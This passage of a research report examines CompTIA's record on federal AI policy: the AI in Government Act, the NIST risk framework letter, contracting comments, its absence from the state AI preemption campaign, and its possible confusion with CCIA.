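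- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the President, would issue guidance on acquiring and using AI. Each agency would publish a plan for following it.
- The Office of Personnel Management would identify the skills needed for federal AI jobs, create or update a job category for them, and forecast hiring.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at about $2 million a year, mainly for four or five staff and a website. GSA opened its center in October 2019, before the bill passed.

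The House took up its version of the bill in September 2020, according to the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020). Congress enacted it that December as part of a large spending law. The final text, U.S. Congress' *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), cut the center's term from ten years to five, so its authority ran out in December 2025 unless Congress renewed it. OMB must update its guidance every two years for a decade.

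CompTIA backed a bill that became law, but no evidence was found that it helped to pass it. The bill is not among the measures that CompTIA's lobbyists reported. Its provision on federal AI jobs is the closest to CompTIA's current business, because an official list of skills could affect which credentials agencies ask for.

### The letter on AI risk

On June 1, 2020, CompTIA (2020) announced that it had joined other technology groups in a letter to Congress. The groups wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to start developing an AI risk management framework, a set of steps organizations can follow to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems.

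The groups asked for the framework in report language, the written instructions that accompany a spending bill. Report language is not legally binding, but agencies usually follow it because the committees that write it also decide their budgets. Congress went further and required the framework by law in the *National AI Initiative Act*, part of the defense authorization law for fiscal 2021. NIST published the first version in January 2023.

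CompTIA's one-sentence announcement does not name the other groups, so CompTIA's part in the effort is unclear. The framework is voluntary and does not displace any state law, so backing it did not commit CompTIA to supporting preemption.

### Contracting rules

CompTIA tried to influence federal contracting through its work on a telecoms equipment ban. Section 889 of the defense authorization law for fiscal 2019 stops agencies from buying certain Chinese telecoms and video surveillance equipment. Part B of the ban also stops them from contracting with companies that use the equipment, even if only for work unrelated to the government, so an IT firm could in principle lose federal business because of the cameras in its offices.

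In September 2020, CompTIA filed a notice with GSA supporting changes to Part B that CODSIA, a council of defense and space industry associations, had already requested (CompTIA, 2020). A month earlier, CompTIA had told members that it was ending lobbying on their behalf. The notice was probably a written comment on the rule, in which case it would not appear in disclosure records.

The filing did not concern AI, but CompTIA could have tried to influence AI purchasing the same way, by adding its name to another group's detailed request. Its position on federal AI purchasing since 2023 has not been checked. A search could start with public comments on OMB's AI guidance and GSA's purchasing rules, under both CompTIA's name and GTIA's.

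### The preemption campaign and its signatories

Supporters of preemption argue mainly that a single federal standard would spare companies, especially small ones, the cost of following different AI rules in each state. Americans for Prosperity makes this argument in *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Opponents argue mainly that preemption would override state protections without replacing them with federal ones, as state lawmakers did in a letter covered in StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

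In spring 2025, House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation in their draft of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it, which Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, considers a clear rejection. On July 9, CompTIA praised the finished law for its change to 529 education savings plans, but this doesn't show CompTIA's view of the moratorium, which had already been removed. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), writing only on its own behalf, had urged Senate leaders to keep the moratorium.

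The White House and House leaders tried again that November, this time through the annual defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia objected. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* names OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as supporters of national standards but does not mention CompTIA. Congress passed the defense bill without the provision. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

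Forty-three organizations signed the Americans for Prosperity letter of January 28, 2026, asking Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited time. They included CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association and NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, but not CompTIA or GTIA. The letter is the best evidence on CompTIA's involvement because it lists all its signatories.

Their absence is only weak evidence of their views. Most of the signatories were free-market advocacy groups and think tanks, and at least one large technology association that lobbies heavily on AI, the Information Technology Industry Council, also did not sign.

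In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have blocked state laws on the development of certain AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated models after deployment and passed general laws that also apply to AI. The draft appears to be the Great American AI Act, which StateScoop describes as a draft from the same month that would also preempt state laws for three years.

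No later coverage of the draft under that name was found, but its two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

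On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill with "floor preemption," under which federal rules would set a minimum and more protective state laws would remain in force. The full text had not been published ten days later. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the FRONTIER Act in July. CCIA was not among them, but it is worth checking whether CompTIA or GTIA was.

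### Confusion with CCIA

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has lobbied on AI in ways a reader might expect of CompTIA. Its vice president for federal affairs, Brian McMillan, signed the January letter. Its president, Matt Schruers, represented the industry on a Washington panel in December 2026 (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

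CCIA campaigns for a single national set of AI rules, so floor preemption would give it much less than it wants. In November 2025, its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

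CCIA also opposes individual state bills. It opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a committee hearing in March 2026, and in May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, but he signed it.

CompTIA's old full name, the Computing Technology Industry Association, is similar enough to CCIA's that readers or searches could confuse the two. Reporters call CCIA a "tech trade group," which also described CompTIA until 2025, and CompTIA once lobbied on technology regulation. The name of the speaker or signatory usually shows which group is involved, since Schruers, McMillan and Wagener all work for CCIA.

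The Technology Councils of North America (TECNA) supported the ten-year moratorium, and its position could also be mistaken for CompTIA's. TECNA organized a 2015 Washington fly-in with CompTIA's advocacy arm, according to CompTIA's *Capitol Hill Speaker Series Covers Data Security and the Future of Tech*. A joint event ten years earlier does not show that CompTIA shared TECNA's position, and it is unclear whether the two still work together.

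### The 2015 data breach bill

ProPublica lists the Data Security and Breach Notification Act of 2015, which would have preempted state law, among the bills that lobbyists reported for CompTIA Member Services. The bill would have required companies to protect personal data and to notify people if a breach put them at risk of identity theft, fraud or other financial harm.

At the time, 47 states had breach notification laws and 12 had commercial data security laws, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Data Security and Breach Notification Act of 2015* (2017). The bill would have stopped states from enforcing those laws against the companies it covered. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules instead, and the committee said the bill would not change existing privacy laws.

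Hyman argued for a single standard before a House subcommittee in January 2015, according to the U.S. Congress hearing record. She said a federal law must not become "the 48th standard," with states free to add to it. CompTIA represented more than 2,200 technology companies, and Hyman said many were small or medium-sized and might lack the staff to follow every state's rules. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, replied that businesses comply with 50 different state laws all the time, and warned that a federal law could weaken existing protections.

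CompTIA supported the data breach bill's preemption of state laws but had not yet endorsed the bill. After the committee approved it by 29 votes to 20 in April 2015, CompTIA said in *Data Breach Bill Advances to House Floor* that it still wanted changes. One concern was that a state attorney general might sue a company even after the Federal Trade Commission had taken action against it. The bill reached the House calendar in January 2017 and advanced no further, according to LegiScan's *US HB1770*.

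This history does not establish a position on AI. The breach bill would have replaced state laws on a fairly narrow subject with federal rules. The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked state AI laws on matters as varied as housing discrimination and insurance claims, without a federal standard to replace them. An organization could want one national rule for breach notices and still object to the moratorium.

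CompTIA's interests have also changed since 2015, when Hyman spoke for companies that had to comply with state breach laws. CompTIA no longer has members to represent. GTIA still represents small IT firms, so it has more reason than CompTIA to repeat Hyman's argument. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) made a very similar case for the AI moratorium, arguing that only the largest companies could afford to navigate 50 sets of state rules. GTIA may well favor preemption, but this is a guess because it has said nothing on the subject so far.
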